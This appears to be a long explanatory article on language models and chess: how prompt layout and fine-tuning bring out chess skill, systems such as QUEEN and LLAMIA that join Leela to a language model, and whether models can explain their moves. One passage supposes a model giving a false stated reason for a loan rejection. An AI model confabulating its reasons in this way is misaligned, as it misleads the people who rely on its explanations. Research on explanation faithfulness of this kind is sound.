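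The specialised prompt added no information about the game, so ChatGPT probably improved by recalling a skill it already had. The prompt gave it a role and a goal, banned commentary and repeated the whole game before each move, so it is unclear which of these caused the improvement. The experimenter suspected that the repetition mattered most, since a complete move list resembles the game records in training data. Reading all the moves again may also have given the model more computation to keep track of the board. A useful next test would have been to send the full list without the grandmaster role, and the role without the full list.

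A FEN code gives the position directly, unlike a move list. But in a test described in the comments, GPT-3.5 struggled from the start to update the code correctly during a game. It made its first illegal move on move 7 and many more from about move 13. An intermediate step can help only if the model can write it accurately, and GPT-3.5 had probably seen far fewer FEN codes than move lists.

GPT-4 depended less on the specialised prompt. It beat the experimenter in 24 moves while chatting throughout the game, but it did not recognise the checkmate, even when the experimenter asked what move to make next. The GPT-4 games are weaker evidence because the post includes only some of them.

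Slatton (2023) had much less success with GPT-4. He tried long instructions, descriptions of the board and requests to reason step by step, but the model still lost badly to a program that looked only one move ahead. He first reported that GPT models could not play chess, but then tried gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which beat Stockfish at a level he rated at 1700, lost to the next level and never attempted an illegal move. He estimated its rating at about 1800. *Debunking the Chessboard* put it at about 1750 after hundreds of games with different GPT models and prompts.

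Gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is a completion model, which continues the text it receives. A chat model has further training to take part in conversations, and its software puts markers around each message to show who wrote it. A game record can therefore reach a completion model almost exactly as it appeared in training, whereas a chat model always receives it inside a conversation.

### Dynomight's tests in 2024

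In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight had several language models play chess against Stockfish at a low level. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reports that most played badly, but gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did surprisingly well. OpenAI's models had up to ten attempts to produce a legal move, and if all ten failed, Dynomight chose a legal move at random. The results therefore measure something different from those of the 2023 games, which stopped when ChatGPT could not make a legal move.

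The strongest and weakest models differed in more than their prompts. Rauno points out in *Rauno's Shortform* that Dynomight found no comparable gap between the completion and chat versions of other companies' models. So chat training alone cannot explain why most models played badly.

The training data may have mattered too. Willison (2024) notes in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* that OpenAI included chess games in GPT-4's pretraining, in PGN format and only from players rated 1800 or higher. If other companies' models had seen fewer good games, they may not have had a comparable skill for a prompt to recover.

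Even tiny changes to the prompt affected play. Open models did much worse when the move list ended in a space, as in "1. e4 e5 2. " instead of "1. e4 e5 2." The extra space can change how the tokeniser splits the text into tokens. Many tokenisers attach a space to the start of the next word, so a separate space at the end of a prompt may be unusual in training data.

Dynomight's follow-up showed that GPT-4o, a chat model, could play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct with the right prompt. According to Willison, two changes had the biggest effect:

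| Change to the prompt | Effect on GPT-4o | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
| Add three examples of a game so far and a valid next move | A very large improvement | Restores a format |
| Have the model repeat all the moves before adding its own | Another of the two largest improvements | Restores a format and adds an intermediate step |

Three examples contain far too little chess to teach a model to play well, so they probably showed GPT-4o what kind of text to produce. Trying examples made of random legal moves would help confirm this. When the model repeated the game, its answer became a move list that the next move naturally continued. Writing out the moves also gave it extra computation. To separate these effects, a researcher could put the full list at the end of the user's message, or have the model write an unrelated text of the same length before its move.

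Dynomight also found that listing the legal moves in the prompt made play worse, even though the list was correct and relevant. The list may have made the prompt less like a game record, but the result does not show whether this was the reason.

### Fine-tuning on two layouts

Fine-tuning might recover a skill that a prompt hides. p.b. had passed on a report that a little fine-tuning restored chat models' ability to play chess. *Fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, from a research training programme in the winter of 2023–24, tested whether fine-tuning would work regardless of the prompt's layout.

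The researchers tested gpt-3.5-turbo, a chat model, on about 6,000 games between people, 500 between versions of Stockfish and 300 by GPT models. They stopped each game at a random point and asked the model for the next move. In one prompt layout, a single message contained the whole game so far. In the other, the moves alternated between the user's messages and the model's, as in a real conversation.

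Before fine-tuning, the best prompt led to illegal moves in about 5% of positions. The worst prompt that still reliably produced output in chess notation led to illegal moves in just over 25%. By comparison, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct made illegal moves in about 0.1% of positions as White and 0.25% as Black when given a game record.

Asking the model to play at a 2000 Elo level made little difference, but repeating at the end of the prompt that it should give only its move helped a great deal. Adding three sample answers made play much worse, which did not happen in Dynomight's tests. Dynomight's examples paired a game with a move, whereas these showed only isolated moves, and one of them, "aRxd3#", was not in standard notation. The researchers did not test whether these differences made play worse.

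Fine-tuning a separate copy of the model for each prompt, using the same underlying games, largely removed the differences between wordings of the single-message prompt. Models that received the moves one by one still made more illegal moves than those that received them in a single message. Even the best fine-tuned chat models made more illegal moves than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

The fine-tuned models also chose different moves depending on the layout they were trained on. Those trained on the single-message layout usually agreed with one another. The original model, when given a single message, agreed with them more often than the models trained on the move-by-move layout did. Fine-tuning had apparently not taught the two groups to use the same chess skill.

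The evidence is clearer for legality than for playing strength. The researchers also measured how much worse each move was than Stockfish's choice, and the layouts differed in the same direction but less distinctly. Only legal moves can be scored this way, so to compare the models fairly, the researchers used only positions where all of them had moved legally. This excludes many of the positions where the weaker models had the most trouble.

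The experiment matters for anyone who uses a test to show that a model cannot do something. Let s(f) be a model's score when it receives a task in format f. Its best possible score is

S = the highest value of s(f) over all formats

A model's score in one format, s(f), can equal S but never exceed it. Apart from luck and measurement error, a high score therefore shows that the model can perform at that level, but a low score doesn't show that it can do no better, because it might score higher in another format.

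Fine-tuning could provide an upper limit if it brought the model to roughly the same score in every format, but it did not do this for gpt-3.5-turbo. The researchers point out that the better format is easy to find for chess but may not be for less familiar tasks. They give the example of METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and tests whether a model can copy itself and adapt without human help.

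However, this was one model on one task, and more fine-tuning might have closed the gap. Testing several layouts, and training until performance stops improving, would give much better evidence of a limit, though an untested format might still work.

### A prompt as a search for a program

François Chollet's October 2023 essay *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* compares a language model to a database that stores millions of small programs as well as facts. Each program is a learned way of turning one set of numbers into another. For example, a program might rewrite a text in a particular style.

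Part of a prompt works like a key that selects a program, and the rest is the program's input. In a request to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, "rewrite this in the style of" is the key, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are the input. Rewording the key may select a slightly different program. Chollet therefore describes prompt engineering as a search for the wording that works best, and sees no reason to expect the first attempt to be the best one.

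In chess, the moves are the input and the layout acts as part of the key. This fits ChatGPT's large improvement with the specialised prompt, which contained the same moves and the same request as the conversation. It also fits Slatton's failure with GPT-4. Long instructions may make a task clearer to a person without helping the model recall the skill it needs.

Chollet's account fits less well with the large effects of some small changes to a prompt. He describes the store of programs as continuous, so a small change in wording should select a program that behaves in much the same way. Yet adding a single space to the end of a move list made open models play much worse. The space may be a large change for the model, but Chollet gives no way to measure the distance between two prompts except by their results.

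A single search also can't explain why GPT-4o improved when it repeated the moves. A model reads its own output as it writes, so each repeated move changes the input for the next token. Chollet's comparison still fits if the model searches again at every token, but then the text the model has already written matters as much as the user's prompt.

If gpt-3.5-turbo had one chess program that both layouts could reach, training on the move-by-move layout should have taught the model to find it, which makes the fine-tuning experiment harder to explain. The models chose different moves, which suggests that the layouts used partly separate skills. Finding the right prompt may therefore be the only quick way to reach the better skill.

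Chollet presents the account only as a mental model and recommends using others as well. It is a useful warning against giving up after one prompt, but it predicts little by itself, because any failure could mean either that the program does not exist or that nobody has found the right prompt for it.

### Reasoning models in 2025 and 2026

The chess results from 2023 and 2024 concern models that newer ones have long since replaced. As *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) recounts, Kojima and colleagues found in 2022 that a short phrase could get models to reason through a problem without any worked examples. Many current models reason before they answer without being told to, which makes this kind of prompt less necessary.

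In the glacier example from *Too Late to Recall*, the helpful step was to write down the subject's name. In chess, the equivalent is to rebuild the board from the moves. *ChessArena* (2025) tested this by giving models only the moves, as in blindfold chess. Models without a thinking phase often took shortcuts. Those with one tried to rebuild the board, but this proved very difficult, and only OpenAI's o3 did it satisfactorily.

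Tests on other subjects also suggest that instructions about how to reason have become less important. *From Canonical to Complex* (2025) tried 17 prompts on thermodynamics questions. Short, simple prompts did about as well as several that prescribed a method, and asking models to analyse a problem before answering brought no significant improvement. But average accuracy still ranged from 36% to 54% depending on the prompt, a larger difference than repeated runs of the same prompt would produce.

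Layout can have even larger effects. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which changes to spacing, separators and capital letters moved some models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. It also cites a comparison in which GPT-4 was less sensitive to layout than GPT-3.5, but still affected by it. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* found in 2025 that changing only the character between worked examples could shift accuracy by 30 points.

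These findings do not show how much the newest reasoning models depend on format. The research on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predates them, and a test that relies on worked examples may not reflect how people normally use a reasoning model. No one appears to have repeated the two-layout chess experiment on a leading model from 2026.

Some newer tests also change more than one thing at once. For reasoning questions, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses five prompts, and the one labelled as a change of format also tells the model to think step by step. If that prompt raises the score, the cause could be the layout or the reasoning. A better comparison would vary the layout with the model's reasoning switched off, then again with it switched on. If reasoning removes the difference in scores between layouts, the model can probably convert an unfamiliar format into one it can use.

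### When no text prompt has worked

The specialised chess prompt did not help every model. In the 2023 post, neither Anthropic's Claude nor Meta's Llama-2 13B could play legal chess with or without it. They may have learned too little from their training data or needed another prompt. Slatton's experience with GPT-4 shows why a few failed attempts are not enough to determine which.

Even when a model can play chess, its skill may not extend to unusual positions. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) compared positions like those in training data with positions increasingly unlike them. GPT-5 made illegal moves in 33.8% of positions overall, but in at least 70% of the most unfamiliar ones. If a model has learned only to continue common patterns, a prompt in the familiar format does not give it a general grasp of the rules.

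Knowledge that a model learned from pictures poses a more basic difficulty, because a text prompt cannot reproduce a picture. A user can type a chess game record in the text format the model learned from, but no text prompt can reproduce the picture from which it learned Arvenbrock's number.

The instructions that the ETH group and Wen and colleagues tried made little difference. Models recovered some jersey numbers by drawing before they answered, but only if they had practised this on other items. Without such training, no text prompt in these studies made a model reliably state in words what it had learned only to draw.

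## Playing chess and explaining chess

A prompt may bring out a model's chess skill, but good moves do not show that the model can explain them. Explaining a move takes several abilities, and a model can have some without the others. A full explanation has to be right about where the pieces are, which moves are legal, what follows from the chosen move and why it is better than the alternatives.

### The parts of an explanation

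*Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) includes a position simple enough to show all of these. Uppercase letters are White's pieces, lowercase letters are Black's, and it is Black's turn.

```
8  . . . r . . . .
7  . . . . . . R p
6  p k . . . . . .
5  . p . . . B . .
4  . . . . . N . .
3  P . . . p b P .
2  . P . . . . . P
1  . . . . K . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

The best move is Rd1, which is checkmate.

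| Part of the explanation | A correct statement about this position |
|---|---|
| Where the pieces are | Black has a rook on d8 and a bishop on f3. White's king is on e1. |
| What is legal | Black has 33 legal moves. Black's king cannot go to b7, because White's rook on g7 attacks that square. |
| What follows | On d1 the rook gives check. White's king cannot take it, because the bishop protects it, and Black attacks every other square the king could reach. No other white piece can take the rook. |
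| Why it beats its rivals | Moving the bishop to e2 is legal, but White can take it for nothing, and Black no longer has a forced checkmate. |

A model can choose the right move and explain it wrongly. It might choose Rd1 because rooks often give checkmate on the back row, and never mention the bishop. Without the bishop, White's king would take the rook.

A program can check every statement in this table because one move wins immediately. In most positions, several moves are nearly as good as the best one, and the difference is something like a safer king or a better-placed knight. An engine can measure how much worse one move is than another, but its score doesn't show whether "the knight is badly placed" is the right reason. To judge the reason, researchers usually rely on people or another language model.

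These checks also do not show whether the model chose its move for the reasons it gave, the same doubt that arose about 3...a6 in the Ruy Lopez.

### Three kinds of chess-playing program

The common example of a model that plays chess but cannot explain it runs together three kinds of program.

Chess engines such as Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero (Leela) evaluate a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and can list the best moves for both sides from there, called the principal variation. They therefore show what follows from a move and how much worse the alternatives are, but only in moves and numbers. They don't write prose because nobody built them to, so its absence isn't evidence about whether a language model can put a skill into words.

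Networks trained only on move records learn to predict the next move or character of a game. Their whole vocabulary is chess notation, so they cannot write prose.

General language models have learned from game records and from books and websites about chess. They can produce both moves and prose, so a gap between the two is informative only in their case. A model can also explain chess better than it plays. *Can a Large Language Model play chess?* describes models that commented soundly on the tactic or strategy behind a move, although it was doubtful that they could win a game. In one test game, GPT-4o Mini played an opponent that picked legal moves at random, and the game ended in a draw at the 200-move limit.

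### Reading the board from a network's internal state

Networks trained only on move records seem to keep track of the board. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), Adam Karvonen trained a network to predict the next character of chess games without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Simple classifiers could read from its internal state which piece stood on each square. When he erased a piece from this internal board, the network's next moves tended to fit the changed position, so it was using the information.

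A network's internal state may also contain ideas that players use in explanations. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues looked for six of these ideas, including control of the centre and knight outposts (secure, advanced squares for a knight). They studied a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. It receives the board code, so unlike Karvonen's network, it does not have to reconstruct the board from moves.

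The researchers trained classifiers to recognise positions that experts had picked to illustrate each idea. In the early layers, the best classifiers were right about 80–85% of the time for well-defined ideas. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy typically dropped to 50–65%. On positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting places of the pieces, the best method's accuracy fell by 4 to 11 percentage points.

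Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's representations become more "alien" as it gets closer to choosing a move. But one of their classifiers, which read the network's state at every token and so had more information than the others, scored only 57–67% on ordinary positions, against 77–86% for the best method. A low score can therefore come from a poor classifier, and the deeper layers may hold the same ideas in a form that these classifiers could not read.

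Even a perfect reading of the board would supply only the first row of the table above, showing that Black's bishop is on f3 but not that it protects d1. The researcher also has to do the translating, by training a classifier on labelled examples to turn the network's numbers into the name of a piece. The network itself has no way to turn those numbers into words. To find out whether it could be given one, researchers have to connect a chess network to a language model.

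### QUEEN: a chess network joined to a language model

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, Princeton, October 2026) describes QUEEN, which combines a version of Leela with SmolLM3-3B, a small general language model with little or no special chess training. Leela has 240 million weights and plays at a nearly superhuman level even without searching ahead. Earlier research had found that Leela's internal state contains the arrangement of the pieces, the legal moves and likely continuations.

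The two networks communicate through cross-attention. Leela represents each of the 64 squares as a list of numbers. From each square s, the connecting layers compute a key k_s, which helps decide whether the square is relevant, and a value v_s, which holds the information to pass on. For each word it processes, the language model supplies a query q. Leaving out a scaling factor, the layers then compute

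weight of square s = exp(q · k_s) / (sum of exp(q · k_r) over all 64 squares r)

information added = tanh(α) × (sum of weight × v_s over all 64 squares)

For a word about the bishop on f3, the model can thus draw mostly on information from that square. The number α controls how strongly the connection affects the language model. It starts at zero, where tanh(α) is also zero, so at first the language model works exactly as it did before. Training then gradually strengthens the connection's effect. QUEEN has 16 such connections at different depths, with about 470 million weights in total.

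Bhaskar and colleagues first trained only the connections and a set of new tokens for squares and pieces, keeping both original networks frozen. This training ran in four stages, using questions about positions and answers that a program had worked out.

| Stage | Example of a question | Correct on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces now | Which pieces are on the g-file? | 99.97% |
| Moves now | Which pieces can give check? | 98.97% |
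| Pieces after one to eight moves | Once the bishop has gone to h4, what is on the fourth row? | 99.97% |
| Moves after one to eight moves | Once the pawn has gone to e4, what attacks or defends d5? | 96.07% |

These questions are bridging examples, the remedy p.b. proposed for a model that cannot talk about its videos. After training on them, the combined model could state almost without error where the pieces are and which moves are legal, on the current board and on later ones, but it had not learned to say why a move is good.

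For that, the researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to explain 15,000 positions. They kept the roughly 8,600 explanations whose recommended move was legal and not a serious mistake, and trained the combined model on them, this time changing the language model's own weights too. The model could now write fluent explanations, but it often recommended weak or illegal moves. Seven rounds of further training improved it. Each round worked as follows:

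1. The current model explains a position and names three promising moves. If all three are bad, Stockfish's best move replaces the worst.
2. The model explains the three positions that these moves lead to. If one of those explanations recommends a mistake, the process starts again from that position.
3. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, combines the three explanations into one for the original position, with instructions to add nothing new.
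4. A program finds the first point where the new line of play differs from the model's original line, and discards the new explanation if Stockfish rates its move there as illegal or worse.
5. The model trains on the explanations that remain, usually about 250,000.

The procedure imitates a standard rule for improving evaluations in games:

value of a position = highest of −(value of the position after each move)

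The minus sign reflects that what is good for the opponent is bad for the player. In QUEEN's training, text replaces the numbers. An explanation of a position draws on explanations of the positions one move later, and training teaches the model to write it without looking ahead step by step. After several rounds, the effects of many steps of search can accumulate in the weights. This process relies heavily on Stockfish, which supplies missing moves and determines which explanations are kept.

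The table compares QUEEN with two frontier models at high reasoning effort. A line of play counts as mistake-free if no move in it lowers the expected win rate by 10 percentage points or more.

| Measure | QUEEN | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated Elo | 2697 | 2201 | 2071 |
| First move free of mistakes, 1,000 puzzles | 91.6% | 82.5% | 81.9% |
| Whole line free of mistakes, same puzzles | 68.8% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
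| Covers the relevant alternatives (1–5) | 3.51 | 3.55 | 3.51 |
| Uses chess concepts correctly (1–5) | 2.76 | 3.30 | 3.61 |
| Fluency (1–5) | 4.45 | 4.98 | 4.99 |

QUEEN's rating is close to 2730, the median for grandmasters in fast games on the website Lichess. Each model played only 32 games, four against each of eight engines. If no games were draws, the Elo formula implies an error margin of about 160 to 180 points either way. QUEEN's lead of almost 500 points over Gemini is far too large to be luck, but Gemini's 130-point lead over Sol could easily be luck.

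On the puzzles, QUEEN led Gemini by nine percentage points on the first move but by only two on the whole line. When the first move was sound, QUEEN's line stayed free of mistakes 75% of the time (68.8 out of 91.6), compared with 81% for Gemini. On 1,000 positions from ordinary games, the same calculation gives 69% for QUEEN and 71% for Gemini. This does not prove that QUEEN looks ahead less well, because it may have found the first move in harder positions, where the continuation is also harder. Still, QUEEN's lead in choosing moves did not fully extend to showing what follows from them.

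It did worst on chess concepts. For example, an explanation might claim there is a fork when no piece attacks two others. The training procedure helps explain this, because it uses Stockfish to check the moves but has no check on the prose. If the moves in an explanation are good, a false claim about a fork can end up in the next round's training data.

GPT-5.6 Sol assigned the scores for concepts and fluency, but it was also one of the models under test and had written the explanations that QUEEN first learned from. Sol ranked its own use of concepts highest, so its lead over Gemini is suspect. A bias towards its own output cannot explain why it also ranked Gemini above QUEEN, although a bias towards the style of frontier models might. Ratings by strong human players would be better evidence.

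Two further experiments tested what QUEEN's skill depends on. In one, the researchers removed either Leela or the question stages and measured the model after it had trained on Sol's explanations. The full version had a rating of 1782 and chose a sound first move in 73.9% of the puzzles. That share fell to 9.7% without Leela, when the model had the same board written out as text, and to 1.3% with Leela but without the questions. Both reduced versions had a rating of 514, the same as a model that had lost all 32 of its games. The attached chess network was therefore nearly useless until bridging examples had taught the language model to interpret it. The comparison doesn't show that these particular questions were necessary, since the version without them had only a few thousand examples to learn the connection from.

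In the other experiment, the first explanations came from templates filled in with Stockfish's hand-written evaluation rules, not from Sol. The rating rose from 2115 to 2497 in three rounds, so strong play did not require explanations written by a frontier model.

Bhaskar and colleagues also tested whether QUEEN copies Leela's move and then adds a reason. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time. That rules out exact copying, but an imperfect copy of Leela would also differ from it most often when the moves are nearly equal. In the researchers' sample explanation, QUEEN names its best move before writing most of the analysis, so writing that later analysis cannot have influenced the choice. The analysis may still describe considerations that influenced the choice inside the network.

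### LLAMIA and the cost of passing knowledge as text

QUEEN plays worse than Leela alone. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of expressing an expert network's knowledge in language, which they call "verbalization debt". They borrow the term from *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (September 2026), which measured something slightly different. In that study, Harini, Singh and colleagues gave a language model access to Leela in two ways and compared the results.

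In the text version, the language model can ask Leela about a position and receives a short written report. The report lists the top moves, how likely Leela would be to play each one, and how good the resulting positions are. The other version, LLAMIA, receives the same report plus 32 tokens computed from Leela's internal state. A small connecting network turns that state into a form the language model can process alongside words. The two versions share the same language model and training method, and verbalization debt is the difference in their performance:

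verbalization debt = score with internal states − score with text alone

The table gives the results for models with 14 billion weights.

| Task | Text only | With internal states | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a human player's move, familiar kinds of game | 45% | 53% | 8 points |
| Predict a human player's move, unfamiliar kinds of game | 39% | 49% | 10 points |
| Rank puzzles by difficulty (correlation) | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
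| Rank puzzles by how interesting players find them (correlation) | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Comment on a move (overlap with human wording) | 33.2 | 45.8 | 12.6 |
| Comment on a whole game (graded by a language model) | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

The debt is smallest in relative terms for predicting moves, where a list of Leela's top moves already helps. It is largest for judging whether a puzzle is interesting, which the written report barely covers. A bigger language model did not make up for the missing information. On the puzzle task, the text version with 14 billion weights scored 0.08, while a version of LLAMIA with four billion scored 0.38.

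The improvement came from what Leela's internal state contained, not just from the extra room to compute that the 32 added tokens gave the model. Harini and colleagues tested this by replacing those tokens with the output of a network that encodes the board but lacks Leela's judgement. The model then scored below the text version on five of the six tasks and matched it on the sixth. Shuffling LLAMIA's own tokens also removed most of the benefit.

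Harini and colleagues argue that an engine's knowledge cannot be translated faithfully into text. Their main comparison supports the narrower claim that this short report leaves out much useful information. A report that covered every legal move, the safety of each king and several lines of play might reduce the debt considerably, but it would be longer, and someone would have to decide in advance what to include.

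Twelve players rated 1700 or higher also compared the two versions' commentary and preferred LLAMIA's in 72% of 180 judgements. LLAMIA's commentary scored 1.7 points higher for strategic insight and 1.1 points higher for accuracy, which suggests that the written report conveyed what was happening on the board better than why a move was strong. With so few players, the difference between 1.7 and 1.1 may not be reliable.

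LLAMIA's language model describes the skill of a separate network rather than its own. Still, its commentary shows that information from the internal state of a network that produces no text can improve what a language model says. In both LLAMIA and QUEEN, this took training that linked the two.

### Whether good moves show understanding

General language models have no expert network attached, so their explanations must come from what they learned themselves. In *ChessQA*, Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) tested 15 of these models on 3,500 questions in five categories that roughly follow the parts of an explanation. The simplest questions ask which pieces are on the board and which moves are legal. Others ask for standard patterns such as pins and forks, for the best move in a short puzzle, and for an engine's evaluation of the position. In the last category, the model sees a move and four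 comments by human experts and must pick the comment that fits.

GPT-5 with reasoning scored highest, at 79.3% overall, compared with 44.0% with reasoning off. It correctly answered 97% of the questions about pieces and rules but only 40% of those about evaluation. Guessing among the five options would get 20%. It could therefore describe the board much better than it could judge which side stood better, and explaining a quiet move depends on that judgment.

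GPT-5's wrong answers included misread boards, contradictory claims about what was legal, and false statements that a question had no answer. In some answers, it analysed the position correctly but then gave a different, worse move. The models' overall results improved significantly when the prompt listed the pieces and their squares, so some apparent errors of judgement came from misreading the board code.

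The questions about comments don't fully test explanation, because recognising a good comment is easier than writing one. GPT-5 has also had several successors since then.

In experiments published in May 2026, Tang questioned the opposite inference, that a model understands chess if it plays good moves. Tang trained KinGPT, a tiny model with 25 million weights, only on positions paired with their best moves, and it cannot write a sentence. On positions with a forced checkmate in one to three moves, its best version found a correct move 84.6% of the time. ChessGPT, which has three billion weights and had trained on chess games, websites and commentary, found one 27.9% of the time.

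KinGPT also beat C1-4B, a language model whose developers had suggested that its reasoning could help explain chess to people. Across 20 types of puzzle, KinGPT chose the right first move 70.3% of the time, compared with 53.6% for C1-4B, although the two models were tested on different samples of puzzles. Since a model without language can do this well, a high puzzle score is not evidence that a model can explain chess. KinGPT's higher score also doesn't prove that C1-4B understands nothing. KinGPT had trained on more than 13 million puzzle positions from the same collection as the test, with only the exact test positions removed.

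Such skill can disappear when the kind of position changes. In the Princeton experiments, C1-4B lost all 32 full games it played. A version of KinGPT trained on about 55,000 positions from engine games found only 2.2% of the checkmates, though the small amount of data may have hurt it as much as the kind of positions.

Tang also gave general models up to ten attempts, with feedback from a chess program. This raised the accuracy of RedPajama, a model with three billion weights, from 1.2% to 21.2%. But the feedback lists legal moves to try, so the higher score is weak evidence of what RedPajama knows. In the position at the start of this section, a model that tried Be2 and then guessed at random among the other 32 moves, without repeating any, would find the checkmate within nine more attempts 28% of the time.

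Move legality is a better test of whether a model has learned the rules, because the rules are the same in every position. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* compared how often models broke the rules in familiar and unfamiliar positions. The results below are for two models from Google and Anthropic at their lowest reasoning settings.

| Type of position | Gemini 3 Flash, illegal moves | Claude Opus 4.6, illegal moves |
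|---|---|---|
| Well-known openings | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| After ten random moves by each side | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Pieces placed at random | 51.6% | 72.0% |

Nearly half of Claude's illegal moves were answers with no move in valid notation, so its figures partly reflect trouble with the format. Gemini made almost no such errors, yet more than half of its moves were illegal when the pieces were placed at random. When it did little reasoning, its grasp of the rules evidently depended on familiar arrangements of pieces.

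In the same study, moderate reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss per move by 72% compared with minimal reasoning. The model lost about 12 centipawns per move in known openings, which is excellent, but about 299 with randomly placed pieces, roughly the value of a knight or bishop. Those positions may also be harder for people, but the study has no human results for comparison.

### Frontier models in late 2026

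The newest models play far better than most of their predecessors. A hobby leaderboard, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, listed these estimates in mid-November 2026. The words after a model's name are its reasoning setting.

| Model | Rating | 95% range | Games | Moves legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
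| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 23 | 98.7% |

The ranges are wide because most models have played few games. The set-up also affects the ratings. chessbenchllm gives each model the board code, a drawing of the board in text characters, all the moves so far and the model's own earlier reasoning. A model may try again after one illegal move but forfeits the game after a second. Gemini 3.1 Pro has almost the same rating on chessbenchllm as in the Princeton tests (2178 and 2201), whereas Sol's is nearly 500 points lower (1587 and 2071). A simple difference between the rating scales cannot explain both results. Different prompts, opponents or rules for illegal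 moves may suit one model better than the other.

Illegal moves have become rare, but they still occur. If 99.5% of a model's first attempts at a move are legal and its errors are independent, it will attempt at least one illegal move in about 18% of 40-move games. If 98.2% are legal, the figure is 52%.

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) also tests how far this skill extends, using 100 computer-generated positions that appear nowhere else. It scores only the chosen move. When the test came out in December 2025, the best frontier model chose the right move less than 40% of the time. Five human players, most of them strong, scored between 40% and 75% on samples of about 20 positions. Most of the models in the table are newer than that result.

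Gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, from 2023, is still the highest-rated model on the leaderboard among those that play without reasoning. Newer models do much worse without reasoning than with it. GPT-5 is rated 220 with reasoning off and 1085 at a medium setting, and GPT-5.2 is rated 645 with reasoning off and 1072 at a high setting.

The common example of a model that plays chess well but cannot explain its moves fits gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct best, since that model continues a game record with a good move and writes nothing about why. Newer models owe much of their strength to text they produce before they move. According to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Gemini 3's reasoning draws on familiar ideas such as piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety. Google has an interest in presenting its models this way, and a model can mention king safety without judging it correctly.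 Some of the benefit may also come from the extra computation, as it did when Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated "Let me think." But a model that plays worse when it cannot write out its reasoning is a poor example of skill that cannot be put into words.

No comparable scores seem to exist yet for explanations by Gemini 4, GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The closest evidence is the Princeton comparison, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol gave a full line of play without a mistake on about two-thirds of the puzzles and received middling marks for their use of chess concepts. These models can explain many of their moves, though not reliably. It is therefore no longer true that frontier models can play chess but cannot explain it, unless "explain" means giving the reasons that actually produced the move, which none of these tests measured.

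## Reporting on a skill the model has learned

To check whether a model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its answer, researchers need to know what the model learned and compare that with what it writes. This is hard in chess, where nobody can list everything that makes a move good. Most researchers therefore teach a model something simpler and ask the model about it.

### Knowing how and knowing that

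The philosopher Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) distinguishes knowing that something is so, such as that bishops move diagonally, from knowing how to do something. One of Ryle's examples is a boy who picks up chess by watching others. The boy knows how to play if he normally makes permitted moves and avoids forbidden ones, even if he can't state the rules, whereas being able to recite the rules is not enough.

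Ryle argued against the idea that acting intelligently always means consulting a fact and then applying it. Consulting facts is itself something people do well or badly. If doing it well required consulting another fact first, the process would never end and nobody could act.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. In their account, someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows that a particular way of riding is a way for them to ride. Ryle's regress doesn't arise, because people can act on a fact without considering it first, as they do when they turn a doorknob. Stanley and Williamson add that the cyclist must know this way of riding in a practical manner, which need not include a description of it.

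Both accounts thus allow for a skill that its owner can't describe. They disagree about whether such a skill counts as knowledge of a fact, but neither predicts which skills a language model will be able to describe.

A description can also sound right but misstate the cause. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and writes that the applicant's income is too low. A researcher can test this explanation by raising only the income. If the model still rejects the application, but approves it when the researcher changes only the applicant's nationality, then nationality was the real reason. Psychologists call a sincere but false explanation confabulation.

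### Four skills learned without written reasoning

*LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, a forum post from 2026, describes a direct test on two small open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The researchers fine-tuned them to answer immediately, with no written steps, on four tasks:

- Sorting. The model puts four to eight different numbers between 1 and 100 in increasing order.
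- Table lookup. One table gives a number for each of several Greek letters, and another gives a colour for each number. The model receives two letters and must name a colour. It has to subtract the smaller number from the larger and look up the result, but the instructions never mention subtraction. If α is 9 and β is 4, the answer is the colour for 5.
- Hot Square Capture. In this invented game, each player has one piece on a 4×4 board and moves it one square up, down or sideways. A piece can capture only when it starts from a "hot" square, one whose column and row numbers add up to an even number.
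- Chess puzzles. The model receives the board code and gives the first move of the solution.

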